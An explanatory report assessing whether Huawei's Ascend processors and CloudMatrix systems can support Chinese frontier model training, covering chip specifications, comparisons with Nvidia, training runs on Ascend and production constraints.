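# Can Huawei's Ascend chips and CloudMatrix systems support Chinese frontier AI model training?

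## What are Ascend chips and CloudMatrix, and how do they compare with Nvidia's systems?

Ascend is a family of AI processors made by Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company. CloudMatrix 384 is a machine that joins 384 Ascend processors through a fast optical network. Huawei launched the Ascend 310 in 2018 and the larger Ascend 910 in 2019. Its leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, and its 950 series of 2026 are China's main domestic alternative to Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) for building frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time.

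The US blacklisting of Huawei cuts the company off from the advanced production lines of TSMC, Samsung and Intel, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. US export controls also restrict China's access to advanced lithography machines and to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside a processor and feeds it data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, argues that these controls limit both the performance and the number of Huawei's chips, although the company obtained many foreign dies and memory stacks for the 910C. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, his keynote at the Huawei Connect conference, Eric Xu (2025), one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, repeated a forecast that mainland China would lag in chip manufacturing "for a relatively long time". Huawei tries to compensate by connecting more chips together than Nvidia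 does.

### Why training depends on the network

Developers build a large language model in stages. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, the model learns from trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour and skills. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. In its first phase, prefill, the chips process the request. In the second, decode, they generate the answer token by token.

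Pre-training a large model on one chip would take centuries, and the model would not fit in the chip's memory, so engineers divide the work among many chips, usually in several ways at once. They can give groups of chips different batches of text and combine the groups' corrections to the model after each step (data parallelism), or place successive layers of the model on different chips (pipeline parallelism). They can also split the arithmetic within a layer, so that chips must combine partial results before the next layer can start (tensor parallelism). Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models use only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts, for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but activates 37 billion per token. If the experts are on different chips, the system must send each token's data to the chips that hold its experts and then send the results back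 (expert parallelism).

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Huawei's own technical description of the system, explains why tensor and expert parallelism are hard to scale. Data and pipeline parallelism create modest traffic between servers. Tensor and expert parallelism need frequent, small, fast exchanges, and chips do no useful arithmetic while they wait for data, so many operators confine both methods to a single server.

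Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) measures that loss. It is the share of a chip's theoretical peak arithmetic that goes into useful model computation. Two formulas connect it to the length of a training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

training time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × MFU)

The 6 is the number of operations per active parameter per token. The forward pass, which produces a prediction, takes one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter, takes about four more.

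Training a model with 40 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations. One CloudMatrix 384, with a peak of about 300 petaflops (300 × 10¹⁵ operations per second), would finish in roughly 309 days if the run used 30% of that peak (an MFU of 30%). Ten of them would take about a month at the same MFU. An MFU of 15% would double the time, so software, which affects MFU, matters almost as much as the chip's specifications.

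### The 910C and its 384-chip machine

The Ascend 910C combines two identical logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with eight stacks of memory in one package. It has 128 GB of memory, reads it at 3.2 terabytes per second, and reaches about 780 teraflops in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training. It has no native support for FP8, an 8-bit format that lets newer chips calculate faster at lower precision.

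Each server has eight of these chips and four of Huawei's Kunpeng general-purpose processors. CloudMatrix 384 has 48 servers in 12 compute racks, with 32 Ascends in each rack. Four more racks hold only network switches. Strictly speaking, CloudMatrix is the name of Huawei's cloud service; the company sells the hardware as the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD.

Any chip in the machine can exchange data with any other at full speed. Every server carries seven first-level switches, each connected to 16 second-level switches in the central racks. The uplinks have as much capacity as the links inside the server, so traffic leaving a server does not hit a bottleneck, a property known as non-blocking. By Huawei's figures, bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within one, and the added delay is under a microsecond. Each second-level switch has 48 ports, one for every server, so expanding the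 machine beyond 384 chips requires another layer of switches or a different layout.

The chips that share a system's fastest network form its scale-up domain. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an analysis from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, put the number of optical transceivers in the machine at 6,912, most of them for the scale-up network. A transceiver turns electrical signals into light and back. Light carries data between distant racks, where copper cables fall short, but the transceivers cost money, draw power and fail. Nvidia announced a comparable design of its own in 2022, with 256 GPUs, and dropped it for those reasons. (SemiAnalysis describes the Huawei links as entirely optical, while Epoch AI describes copper within racks and optics between them.)

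### The comparison with GB200 NVL72

In April 2025, SemiAnalysis compared CloudMatrix 384 with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. The absolute figures below come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, which has a fuller version of the SemiAnalysis table. "Dense" means the peak performance figure does not rely on skipping zeros in the data.

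| | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 | Huawei ÷ Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 384 | 5.3 |
| Racks | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| Dense BF16 compute | 180 petaflops | 300 petaflops | 1.7 |
| Memory capacity | 13.8 TB | 49.2 TB | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 576 TB/s | 1,229 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Power, whole system | 145 kW | 559 kW | 3.9 (SemiAnalysis's article: 4.1) |
| Power per teraflop | 0.81 W | 1.87 W | 2.3 (SemiAnalysis's article: 2.5) |

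Huawei's system has more total compute than Nvidia's only because it has 5.3 times as many chips. Each 910C delivers 780 teraflops, 31% of a Blackwell GPU's 2,500, so the system's total is 1.7 times Nvidia's, as shown in the table. The Ascend is also less power-efficient. Including its share of the networking, each chip draws about 1.5 kW, nearly three quarters of the roughly 2 kW for each Blackwell, while delivering less than a third of the compute.

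Published estimates of the efficiency gap range from 2.3 to 2.6, mostly because the power figures differ. Patel and colleagues divide a power ratio of 4.1 by a compute ratio of about 1.7 and get 2.5. Tom's Hardware's table lists 559 and 145 kW, a ratio of 3.9, which gives 2.3. If Huawei's machine draws 559 kW in both cases, the higher ratio implies an Nvidia rack of about 136 kW. The SemiAnalysis article has 2.5 in its text but 2.6 in its subtitle, which could come from rounding the compute ratio down to 1.6. All of these estimates compare rated power with theoretical peak compute. If one system reaches a lower MFU than the other, it uses relatively more energy per useful operation than the table suggests.

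### Does the extra power matter in China?

SemiAnalysis argues that China has "No Power Constraints, just Silicon Constraints". Its main evidence is that since 2011 China has added as much generating capacity as the entire US grid has. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese electricity prices fell from an average of $90.70 per megawatt-hour in 2022 to $56 in some regions in 2025. This compares a national average with selected regions, so it probably exaggerates the fall.

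The electricity bill is small in any case. The 309-day run above would use about 4.1 gigawatt-hours on a CloudMatrix 384, which would cost roughly $230,000 at the lower price. The same run on Nvidia racks at the same MFU would cost about $100,000. A run a hundred times larger, finished in 100 days, would need about 119,000 Ascend 910Cs drawing 173 megawatts, compared with 37,000 Blackwells drawing 75 megawatts. The extra 82,000 chips would be much harder to find than the extra power. Connecting and cooling another 100 megawatts is a real problem for a single site, but the load is minor for a national grid. If all 800,000 Ascends that Epoch AI estimates Huawei made in 2025 drew as much power as the 910C, they would use about 1.2 gigawatts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.

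SemiAnalysis is right about China's overall power supply, but "no constraints" is too strong. Huawei itself now uses energy efficiency as a selling point. Its press release for a 2026 system advertises new optical parts that save more than 550 kilowatts per machine (Huawei, 2026), nearly as much as a whole CloudMatrix 384 uses.

### Huawei's case for larger systems

Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, told *People's Daily* in June 2025 that clusters could make up for weaker individual chips. In a speech that September, Xu presented a product plan based on this idea, with a new chip generation every year and double the compute each time. The table combines the specifications Tom's Hardware compiled from the speech with the dates Huawei gave a year later.

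| Chip | Huawei's date | FP8 | FP4 | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | early 2025 | – | – | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| 950PR | Q1 2026 | 1 petaflop | 2 petaflops | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| 950DT | Q4 2026 | 1 petaflop | 2 petaflops | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| 960 | Q1 2027 (DT), Q3 2027 (PR) | 2 petaflops | 4 petaflops | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| 970 | 2028 | 4 petaflops | 8 petaflops | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s |

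The two 950 chips share a compute die but differ in memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill and recommendation systems, which need less memory bandwidth, and the 950DT for decode and training. A lab that wants to pre-train on the new generation is therefore waiting for the 950DT.

At its September 2026 conference, Huawei moved up the release of the Ascend 960. Its 2025 plan was to release a single Ascend 960 in the fourth quarter of 2027. The company now expects the 960DT in the first quarter of that year and the 960PR in the third, as TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reported. Huawei also said it had deployed more than 1,000 of its 910C systems, up from just over 300 a year earlier.

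At the same event, David Wang, Huawei's deputy chairman, said that communication takes more than 40% of training time in a 100,000-chip cluster of conventional servers. He also said that in a Huawei simulation, building the cluster from domains of about 4,000 chips instead of eight-chip servers raised MFU 2.75 times (杨, 2026, *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲*, a Chinese report of the speech). These figures are hard to reconcile. If communication takes 40% of the time, eliminating it would make training 1.67 times faster, and a 2.75-fold gain would require communication to take 64%. Yang Chaobin, another Huawei executive, gave a more modest figure that day, saying that Huawei's UnifiedBus network lifts MFU on a 100,000-chip cluster from 20% to 35% (李, 2026, *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*). That 1.75-fold gain is compatible with Wang's figure for communication time, although it would mean hiding nearly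 all of the communication. The 2.75 figure is best treated as marketing until Huawei publishes a measured run.

### The 950 against Blackwell Ultra and Rubin

Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chip, the B300, is newer than the Nvidia chips in the SemiAnalysis comparison. It reaches 13.5 petaflops in FP4, a 4-bit format, which is 6.75 times the Ascend 950's 2 petaflops. Epoch AI calculates that the gap narrows to about 3.4 times per dollar, assuming prices of $40,000 for the B300 and $20,000 for the 950DT, and that the two chips may be about equal in memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei associates FP4 with inference, so FP8 performance is a better guide to training. The 950DT has similar memory bandwidth to Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, but about half its FP8 performance.

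Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei trails by three to four years rests on comparisons of this kind. Epoch expects the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to be the first Ascend to come close to the B200, a Blackwell chip from late 2024. It expects the lag to last until at least 2030. The best mass-production process at SMIC, Huawei's manufacturing partner, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's next chip, Rubin. The 950 and 960 use the same SMIC process, so to double performance with the 960, Huawei has to use larger dies or put more of them in each package, and both make manufacturing failures more likely. Huawei also plans to stack logic dies vertically, but not in an Ascend before 2030.

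The 950 is not clearly faster than the 910C in raw arithmetic. Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by dividing their peak speed by the H100's, using FP8 if the chip supports it and 16-bit arithmetic if it does not. A 910C counts as about 0.8 of an H100 and a 950 as about 0.5. Huawei cut each logic die from roughly 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably because smaller dies are more likely to be free of defects. The 950 adds FP8, more than twice the network bandwidth and, in the DT version, faster memory. These changes help with training, but a team that keeps to 16-bit arithmetic will not get a faster chip.

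Rubin, which Nvidia scheduled for the second half of 2026, widens the gap again. Its memory bandwidth is 22 terabytes per second, more than five times the 950DT's. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's per-chip lead in FP4 performance to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. Huawei's own figures imply a similar gap. Xu said the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a planned system of 8,192 Ascend 950DTs in 160 cabinets, would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's Rubin rack and 56.8 times as many processors. He assumed that the rack, then called NVL144, held 144 GPUs, but Nvidia was counting dies, and the rack holds 72 packaged GPUs. Huawei therefore needs 114 times as many chips for 6.7 times the computing power, which means each Rubin GPU has about 17 times the computing power of a 950DT. If the 960DT arrives early in 2027 with twice the 950's performance, that ratio will fall to about 8.5.

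### The 8,192-chip SuperPoD

On paper, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD is a scale-up domain with 8 exaflops (8,000 petaflops) of FP8 compute and 1,152 terabytes of memory. Its network differs from CloudMatrix's. Epoch AI points out that Huawei cannot build a non-blocking network for thousands of chips, so it uses a hierarchy: 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod of 1,024 chips, and eight pods joined by a further layer of switches. Neighbouring chips have short, fast connections, but data for a distant chip passes through several shared links, any of which may be congested.

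The advertised bandwidths therefore measure different things. Huawei advertises 2 terabytes per second per chip, or about 1 in each direction, slightly more than Blackwell's 0.9. In an Nvidia rack, all 72 GPUs can send at their full rate at the same time. The SuperPoD figure is the rate at which a chip can send data into the shared network, which doesn't guarantee that the data will arrive at that rate. Huawei has not published the bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of the machine can send to the other half, so outsiders cannot judge how well a training job would run across all 8,192 chips.

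Nvidia's design also has a sharp drop in bandwidth, from 900 gigabytes per second per GPU inside a Blackwell Ultra rack to 100 for traffic that leaves it, so engineers have to keep the heaviest exchanges inside the rack. Huawei's approach offers the most for large MoE models, because spreading the experts over many chips produces many very small messages, which makes each link's bandwidth matter less. Even so, the software has to keep most of the traffic local.

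It is unclear whether any customer has a full-size SuperPoD, which Huawei planned for the fourth quarter of 2026. The company first publicly displayed an Atlas 950 at a Shanghai conference in July (Li, 2026, *Huawei to unveil largest Ascend SuperPoD at Xi-opened WAIC*). That machine had 1,024 chips, according to *华为“韬定律”新进展* (2026) from Tencent's technology news desk (腾讯科技). In September Huawei said that its 950-series systems had entered commercial use. The cloud service it announced at the same time also runs on 1,024 chips, with launch dates of 30 September in China and 30 November abroad, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported that the first cluster of 950DT chips,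 the version for training, started work only in mid-November.

A system of 1,024 chips is exactly one pod, as Epoch AI describes the design. It does not need the top layer of switches, where congestion between distant chips would be worst, so its performance is not enough to establish how well the full machine will work.

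## Which large models have been trained on Ascend, and what went wrong at DeepSeek?

The best-known attempt to train a leading Chinese model on Ascend failed. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and planned to launch the successor, R2, in May, but the launch was delayed. The Financial Times reported in August that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's offices, but DeepSeek still could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept working with Huawei on inference.

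The Financial Times based this account on unnamed sources and gave no error log, loss curve or cluster size, so outsiders cannot tell whether the runs crashed, ran too slowly or produced a poor model. The chips may not have been the only cause of the delay. The article also said that data labelling took longer than expected and that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, was unhappy with R2's progress. The Information, also citing unnamed sources, had reported his dissatisfaction in June. DeepSeek released V3.1 a week after the Financial Times story, V3.2 in December and the V4 family in 2026.

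### What has to change when code moves from CUDA

Most AI code runs on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. Huawei's equivalent is CANN, which contains the runtime, a library of ready-made operations, a compiler and the software that moves data between chips. MindSpore, Huawei's framework for defining and training models, runs on top of CANN and is comparable to PyTorch, which most researchers use. PyTorch programs can also run on Ascend through an adapter called torch_npu.

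Ordinary PyTorch code is fairly easy to move to Ascend. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes an image and text model trained and served entirely on Ascend. Adding one import redirected the program's CUDA calls to the Ascend runtime. The kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on the chip, were harder to move. The team rebuilt the image decoder modules that depended on flash_attn, a popular attention library that does not exist on Ascend. It also rebuilt the fast path for mixture-of-experts layers, because the GPU version was written in Triton, a language for GPU kernels.

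CUDA kernels are hard to port to Ascend because the chips work differently. A CUDA programmer writes code for one thread, and the GPU runs thousands of threads at once (single instruction, multiple threads, or SIMT). An Ascend 910C has a powerful unit for multiplying matrices and a weaker vector unit that applies each instruction to a block of data (single instruction, multiple data, or SIMD). The programmer must also plan when data moves into the chip's small local memories. The 950 narrows this difference. In his 2025 keynote, Xu said that it supports SIMT alongside SIMD and can fetch memory in pieces of 128 bytes, down from 512. CUDA kernels still need porting, but programmers should be able to keep their structure more often, and code that reads scattered data should waste less bandwidth.

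A kernel that runs can still give slightly wrong results. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such fault at the state-owned operator China Telecom. Before officially launching a run on thousands of devices, the team found that the training loss, which measures prediction error, diverged between hardware platforms. When the engineers matched the architecture, settings, weights and data, the first loss value agreed. This ruled out the forward pass as the source, but the backward pass still differed. By comparing intermediate values, they found that the software framework was inconsistently applying weight decay, a routine step that shrinks the model's weights slightly at each update. After they fixed this, the loss curves matched.

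Some faults appear only in larger models. 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026) describes a livestream in which China Telecom's engineers said that a trillion-parameter model had reached a lower loss than their 285-billion-parameter one but scored worse in evaluations. The cause was a small numerical mismatch between training and inference, which had not harmed the smaller model's results. The engineers had to align the calculations layer by layer, to within 8 × 10⁻⁸.

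Faults like these could explain a failed run at DeepSeek, though no public evidence links them to R2. Inference has similar problems. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) reports that serving two DeepSeek-V4-Flash models on a 16-device Ascend machine required twelve source-code patches. One bug silently corrupted the output when the model was split into pipeline stages. The standard deployment used a single stage, so that code had never been run.

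### Models trained on Ascend

Other developers have trained large models on Ascend. According to 量子位, Huawei said in September 2026 that more than 40 models had been trained natively on Ascend and CANN. The strongest public record is for Xing4.1-Preview, a China Telecom model with downloadable weights. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), by the company's Xingchen AGI Lab, documents the model's pre-training. In the table, NPU (neural processing unit) is Huawei's term for an AI processor.

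| Model | Developer | Parameters | Chips | Stage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | Huawei | 135 billion | 8,192 Ascend NPUs | Pre- and post-training | Developer's technical report |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | Huawei | 718 billion (39 billion active) | About 6,000 Ascend NPUs | Pre- and post-training | Developer's technical report |
| Spark X1 | iFlytek | About 70 billion | Ascend | Training | Company statements |
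| GLM-Image | Zhipu | 16 billion | Ascend | Training | Company statements |
| TeleChat3-MoE | China Telecom | 105 billion to 1.1 trillion | Up to 8,192 Ascend devices | Training | Technical report written with Huawei |
| Xing4.1-Preview | China Telecom | 285 billion (17 billion active) | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | Pre-training | Technical report, open weights |
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | 1.6 trillion | About 50,000 "domestic chips" | Training | Not enough to establish Ascend |

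LongCat-2.0 would be the largest entry by far if it was trained on Ascend, but "domestic" chips could also come from Cambricon, Moore Threads, Baidu's Kunlunxin or Alibaba's T-Head.

The table omits GLM-5, Zhipu's large language model of early 2026, because the evidence that it was trained on Ascend is weak. Many websites say it was, but Zhipu's launch statement mentioned domestic chips for inference. *SLAI T-Rex*, a 2026 paper discussed below, cites the GLM-5 report as an example of post-training work tied to CUDA or Google's TPU chips. The websites may have confused GLM-5 with GLM-Image, a much smaller image generator.

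The TeleChat3 entry also calls for some caution. Liu and colleagues report successfully training end to end at up to a trillion parameters on 8,192 devices, but their report is mainly about infrastructure. A year later the same company was again working on a trillion-parameter model, and its engineers still called that scale uncharted territory.

### How China Telecom fitted a model to the chip

The Xing4 team designed its model around the 910C's weaker vector unit and limited memory bandwidth, choosing 45 wide layers over 60 narrower ones. This made the matrix multiplications larger and reduced the number of small steps between them. Training throughput rose by about 10%.

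They also dropped pipeline parallelism, because chips at later stages have to wait for earlier ones. With four stages and eight batches, chips would in theory spend about 27% of the time waiting. Instead, the team spread the model's parameters over the chips inside each SuperPoD and kept a full copy in every SuperPoD, so only the combined corrections crossed the slower links between SuperPoDs. In tests on 1,024 NPUs, this cut a training step from 36.4 to 31.8 seconds. Removing duplicated work in the optimizer, which updates the parameters, cut it to 28.9 seconds, and starting some of the backward calculations earlier cut it to 24.5.

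*HyperParallel-FSDP* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this sharding method on a 505-billion-parameter model running on 384 cards. Communication took only 2.9% of each step. The test demonstrated scale and did not produce a finished model, but it supports Huawei's argument that a large, fast network can make up for some of the chip's limits.

Background tasks on the servers' CPUs also sometimes delayed the threads that send work to the Ascend chips. Reserving CPU cores for training raised throughput by 1–2% on 512 accelerators and by 5–10% on 8,192. A small delay on one server matters more in a large cluster because thousands of chips may have to wait for that server.

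China Telecom's engineers also said in their livestream that the 910C had started at 60% of the performance of equivalent Nvidia computing power, that tuning had raised training efficiency to 93%, and that the cluster was available more than 96% of the time. Without a named Nvidia chip, model and test, nobody can check the 93% figure, which is certainly not an MFU.

### How good are the Ascend-trained models?

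Xing4.1-Preview does well against models of moderate size. In the November 2026 rankings of SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, it scored 96.2 on agent tasks, tied for third with Hy3 and 0.4 points behind the leader. It also came third in coding, with 73.3, ten points ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731. But V4-Flash is the lighter of DeepSeek's V4 models, and the top agent scores are so close that they hardly separate the leaders. These results do not show that Xing4.1-Preview matches DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3.1 Pro or Qwen4-Max.

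There is also no good evidence that those three flagships were trained on Ascend. DeepSeek-V4 runs on Ascend for inference, but that doesn't show which chips DeepSeek used to pre-train it. Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, trained its earlier K2 model on Nvidia H800s, and *SLAI T-Rex* places the company's 2026 work in the same CUDA or TPU category as GLM-5. Alibaba's Qwen team is turning to another domestic supplier. It was already training its next model on T-Head chips, according to a November headline on the site of the business outlet Yicai (第一财经), which also published *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026).

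### Tuning DeepSeek-V4-Pro on CloudMatrix

The most detailed public measurements of a very large model on CloudMatrix 384 come from *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), by a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute. The team further trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, to turn business problems such as scheduling and transport into mathematical models that a computer can solve. MFU was 11.67% with their initial open-source setup, and they raised it to 34.22%, so the same hardware did 2.93 times as much useful work.

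At the start, communication took 52.2% of the chips' measured working time. Tensor and data parallelism accounted for nearly half of that communication time, and passing data between pipeline stages accounted for 37%, much of it spent waiting. Expert parallelism, which CloudMatrix's network should suit especially well, accounted for only 14.5%, a low share that the team credits to the fast interconnect. The team then split the attention layers over two chips instead of four, divided the pipeline into finer pieces and filled some of the waiting time with other calculations.

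The matrix unit was busy more than 95% of the time when multiplying the experts' matrices, but DeepSeek's sparse attention ran much less efficiently. Sparse attention saves work on long texts by letting each token attend to only a selected part of the earlier text, but the selected data are scattered in memory. In the backward pass, one sparse-attention kernel took 16.86% of all computing time, and its vector unit did arithmetic for only about 9.5% of that time. For the rest, the chip was mostly moving data and working out addresses.

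Much of that movement was unnecessary because the kernel fetched blocks of earlier text again for each token, even though neighbouring tokens selected almost identical blocks. The researchers built an AI agent, AuraKernel, that rewrites kernels and tests them on the hardware. It made the backward kernel 1.21 to 1.24 times as fast by handling neighbouring tokens together. A simpler normalization kernel became 11.9 times as fast. Sparse attention therefore remained slow even after this tuning.

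None of this demonstrates pre-training, because DeepSeek had already done that and the Shenzhen team started from its finished weights. The team's published stability test used the smaller V4-Flash on 128 NPUs with 64 GB of memory each. That is half of a 910C's total, so the NPUs appear to be single dies, which would make them equivalent to 64 chips. The test ran for 800 steps, each with 128 sequences of at most 8,192 tokens, for a total of at most 0.84 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training used 14.8 trillion, more than 17,000 times as many. The MFU is still informative about pre-training, because post-training all of a model's parameters involves the same forward and backward passes. It remains untested whether thousands of chips could keep that pace for weeks without faults building up.

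### What MFU means for training time

Huawei reported an MFU above 50% for Pangu Ultra and 30% for Pangu Ultra MoE. Pangu Ultra is a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token and so avoids the traffic between experts. Meta reported 38% to 43% for Llama 3 405B, also dense, on Nvidia H100s. Ascend's percentages are therefore respectable, but its chips have a lower peak throughput. At 34.22% MFU, a 910C does about 267 teraflops of useful work, compared with roughly 400 for each of Meta's H100s.

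If Xing4.1-Preview trained at the Shenzhen team's MFU of 34.22%, 8,192 chips would need roughly 13 hours per trillion tokens, or 11 days for a run of 20 trillion. The model has 17 billion active parameters, so each trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10²³ operations. At 780 teraflops per chip, the chips have a combined peak of 6.39 × 10¹⁸ operations per second.

China Telecom's measurements show how optimistic the 13-hour figure could be for long texts. Its 24.5-second step processed 16 sequences of 262,144 tokens, or about 171,000 tokens per second on 1,024 NPUs. Eight times as many NPUs would need more than eight days per trillion tokens, even if the speed rose in proportion. The simple formula leaves out searching through earlier text. In one profiled layer, the two kernels that handle this search took 52% of the forward computing time. Developers usually do most pre-training on much shorter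 sequences, so the real average was probably closer to 13 hours. If "NPU" means a single die in either count, that estimate could change by a factor of two.

### Is Huawei's software mature?

Analysts disagree about how mature Huawei's software is. Epoch AI wrote in September 2026 that CANN was years behind CUDA, while SemiAnalysis described Huawei's ecosystem as mature a month later. China Telecom's run partly supports SemiAnalysis, because it shows that a capable team can now pre-train a large model on Ascend. But Liu and colleagues had 17 co-authors from Huawei, and most developers will not get that much help. The Shenzhen team's starting MFU of 11.67% is closer to what an outside group can expect from published code. Yu calls Ascend and CANN one of the most mature alternatives to CUDA, but still had to write those twelve patches. On this evidence, Epoch AI is more accurate about the software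 most developers would use, although the gap with CUDA no longer rules out large training runs.

DeepSeek has returned to Ascend for inference. According to TechNode, in December 2026 it released the code it uses to serve its models on Huawei's chips and said that Ascend 950s already handled substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek also reportedly plans to train V5 on the 950 in 2027. Inference requires only the forward pass, so experience with it will help less with the backward kernels, which the Shenzhen team found took the largest single share of computation.

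## How many Ascend chips can Huawei make?

DeepSeek can train V5 on the Ascend 950 only if Huawei has enough of the chips to sell. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted at its September 2026 conference that supply could not keep up with demand. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascends in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. Production in both years relies on parts from abroad. A 910C needs two logic dies, eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and a packaging line to join them. Chinese factories can now make the dies in quantity, but they cannot yet make enough HBM.

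### The stock of TSMC dies

US export controls barred Huawei from TSMC's advanced lines in 2020, and it then ordered through other companies. Patel and colleagues reported in April 2025 that Huawei had obtained about $500 million of TSMC's 7-nanometre wafers through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. They counted 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 of the older 910B, which uses one die, and 1.05 million of the 910C, which uses two.

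Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, had given a lower figure in March in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Government officials told him that Huawei had more than 2 million TSMC dies. That is enough for a million 910Cs, but his industry sources said that only about 75% of them survived packaging, which would leave 750,000. A total of 2.9 million dies is also "more than 2 million", so the two accounts are compatible.

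TechInsights, an Ottawa firm that takes chips apart, found TSMC dies in several Ascend 910Cs, along with older memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Notebookcheck reported TSMC's reply that TechInsights had already analysed this die in October 2024 and that TSMC had since stopped making and selling such chips.

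A few samples cannot establish what share of all Ascends used TSMC dies, but the stock of those dies was large enough to supply nearly all the Ascends Huawei sold. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and forecasts 805,000 for 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. The chips from both years contain about 2 million dies. The analysis, published in September 2025, projected that the stock would run out within nine months.

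### What SMIC can make

In early 2025, SMIC's SN2 plant in Shanghai was the only factory in China making 7-nanometre chips. CSIS's sources put its output at 20,000 wafers a month and its yield on Ascend dies, the share that work fully, at about 20%. A wafer holds about 80 of these dies, so about 16 per wafer worked fully. At that yield, and with a quarter of packages failing, making a million 910Cs a year would take about 14,000 wafers a month.

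SMIC was short of American etching, deposition and inspection machines, but got them from Chinese firms that had bought them legally and had some to spare. It expected to reach 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. Patel and colleagues estimated its advanced capacity at 45,000 by then and 60,000 in 2026. A million 910Cs would therefore need less than a third of the capacity in either forecast.

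Ascend chips compete for SMIC's wafers with Huawei's phone chips and with chips from its rival Cambricon. Tom's Hardware reports that Cambricon's yield is also about 20%. The Chinese government has directed SMIC to license its two most advanced processes to another foundry, Hua Hong, according to Ahmad and Wagner's *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (2026). That could eventually ease the competition for wafers.

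The 20% yield is disputed. *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, by Tsai and Li, says the Financial Times reported a yield of nearly 40% in February 2025, with a target of 60%. Allen's sources insisted that the true figure was still 20%, and he suggested that the newspaper's sources might have counted dies that work at reduced performance.

### Why large dies yield badly

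If fatal defects fall at random across a wafer, the chance that a die has none shrinks exponentially with its area:

yield = e^(−defect density × area)

Epoch AI gives the example of the Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip. If 70% of these chips work, the process leaves about one fatal defect per 384 mm², and only about 12% of 800 mm² dies would work. At the same defect density, about 18% of the 910C's 665 mm² dies and 35% of the 950's 400 mm² dies would work. The 70% is an assumption, so these percentages are illustrative, not measured yields. The 950 also uses SMIC's newer N+3 process, which may have more defects.

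The formula also gives a rough check on the disputed yield. CSIS's report put SMIC's yield on Huawei's Kirin phone chips at 50–70%. A 40% yield on the large Ascend die would imply a yield of about 83% on a Kirin-sized chip, far above that range, while a 20% yield would imply 72%, just above it. The 20% figure fits better, unless the 40% figure includes partly working dies.

Smaller dies also waste less of each wafer. By a standard geometric estimate, a wafer holds about 143 dies of 400 mm². In the illustration, about 50 of them work, enough for 25 Ascend 950s. A wafer of the older design yields 14 good dies, enough for seven 910Cs. Each 950 has less computing power than a 910C, but a wafer of 950s delivers more than twice as much as a wafer of 910Cs.

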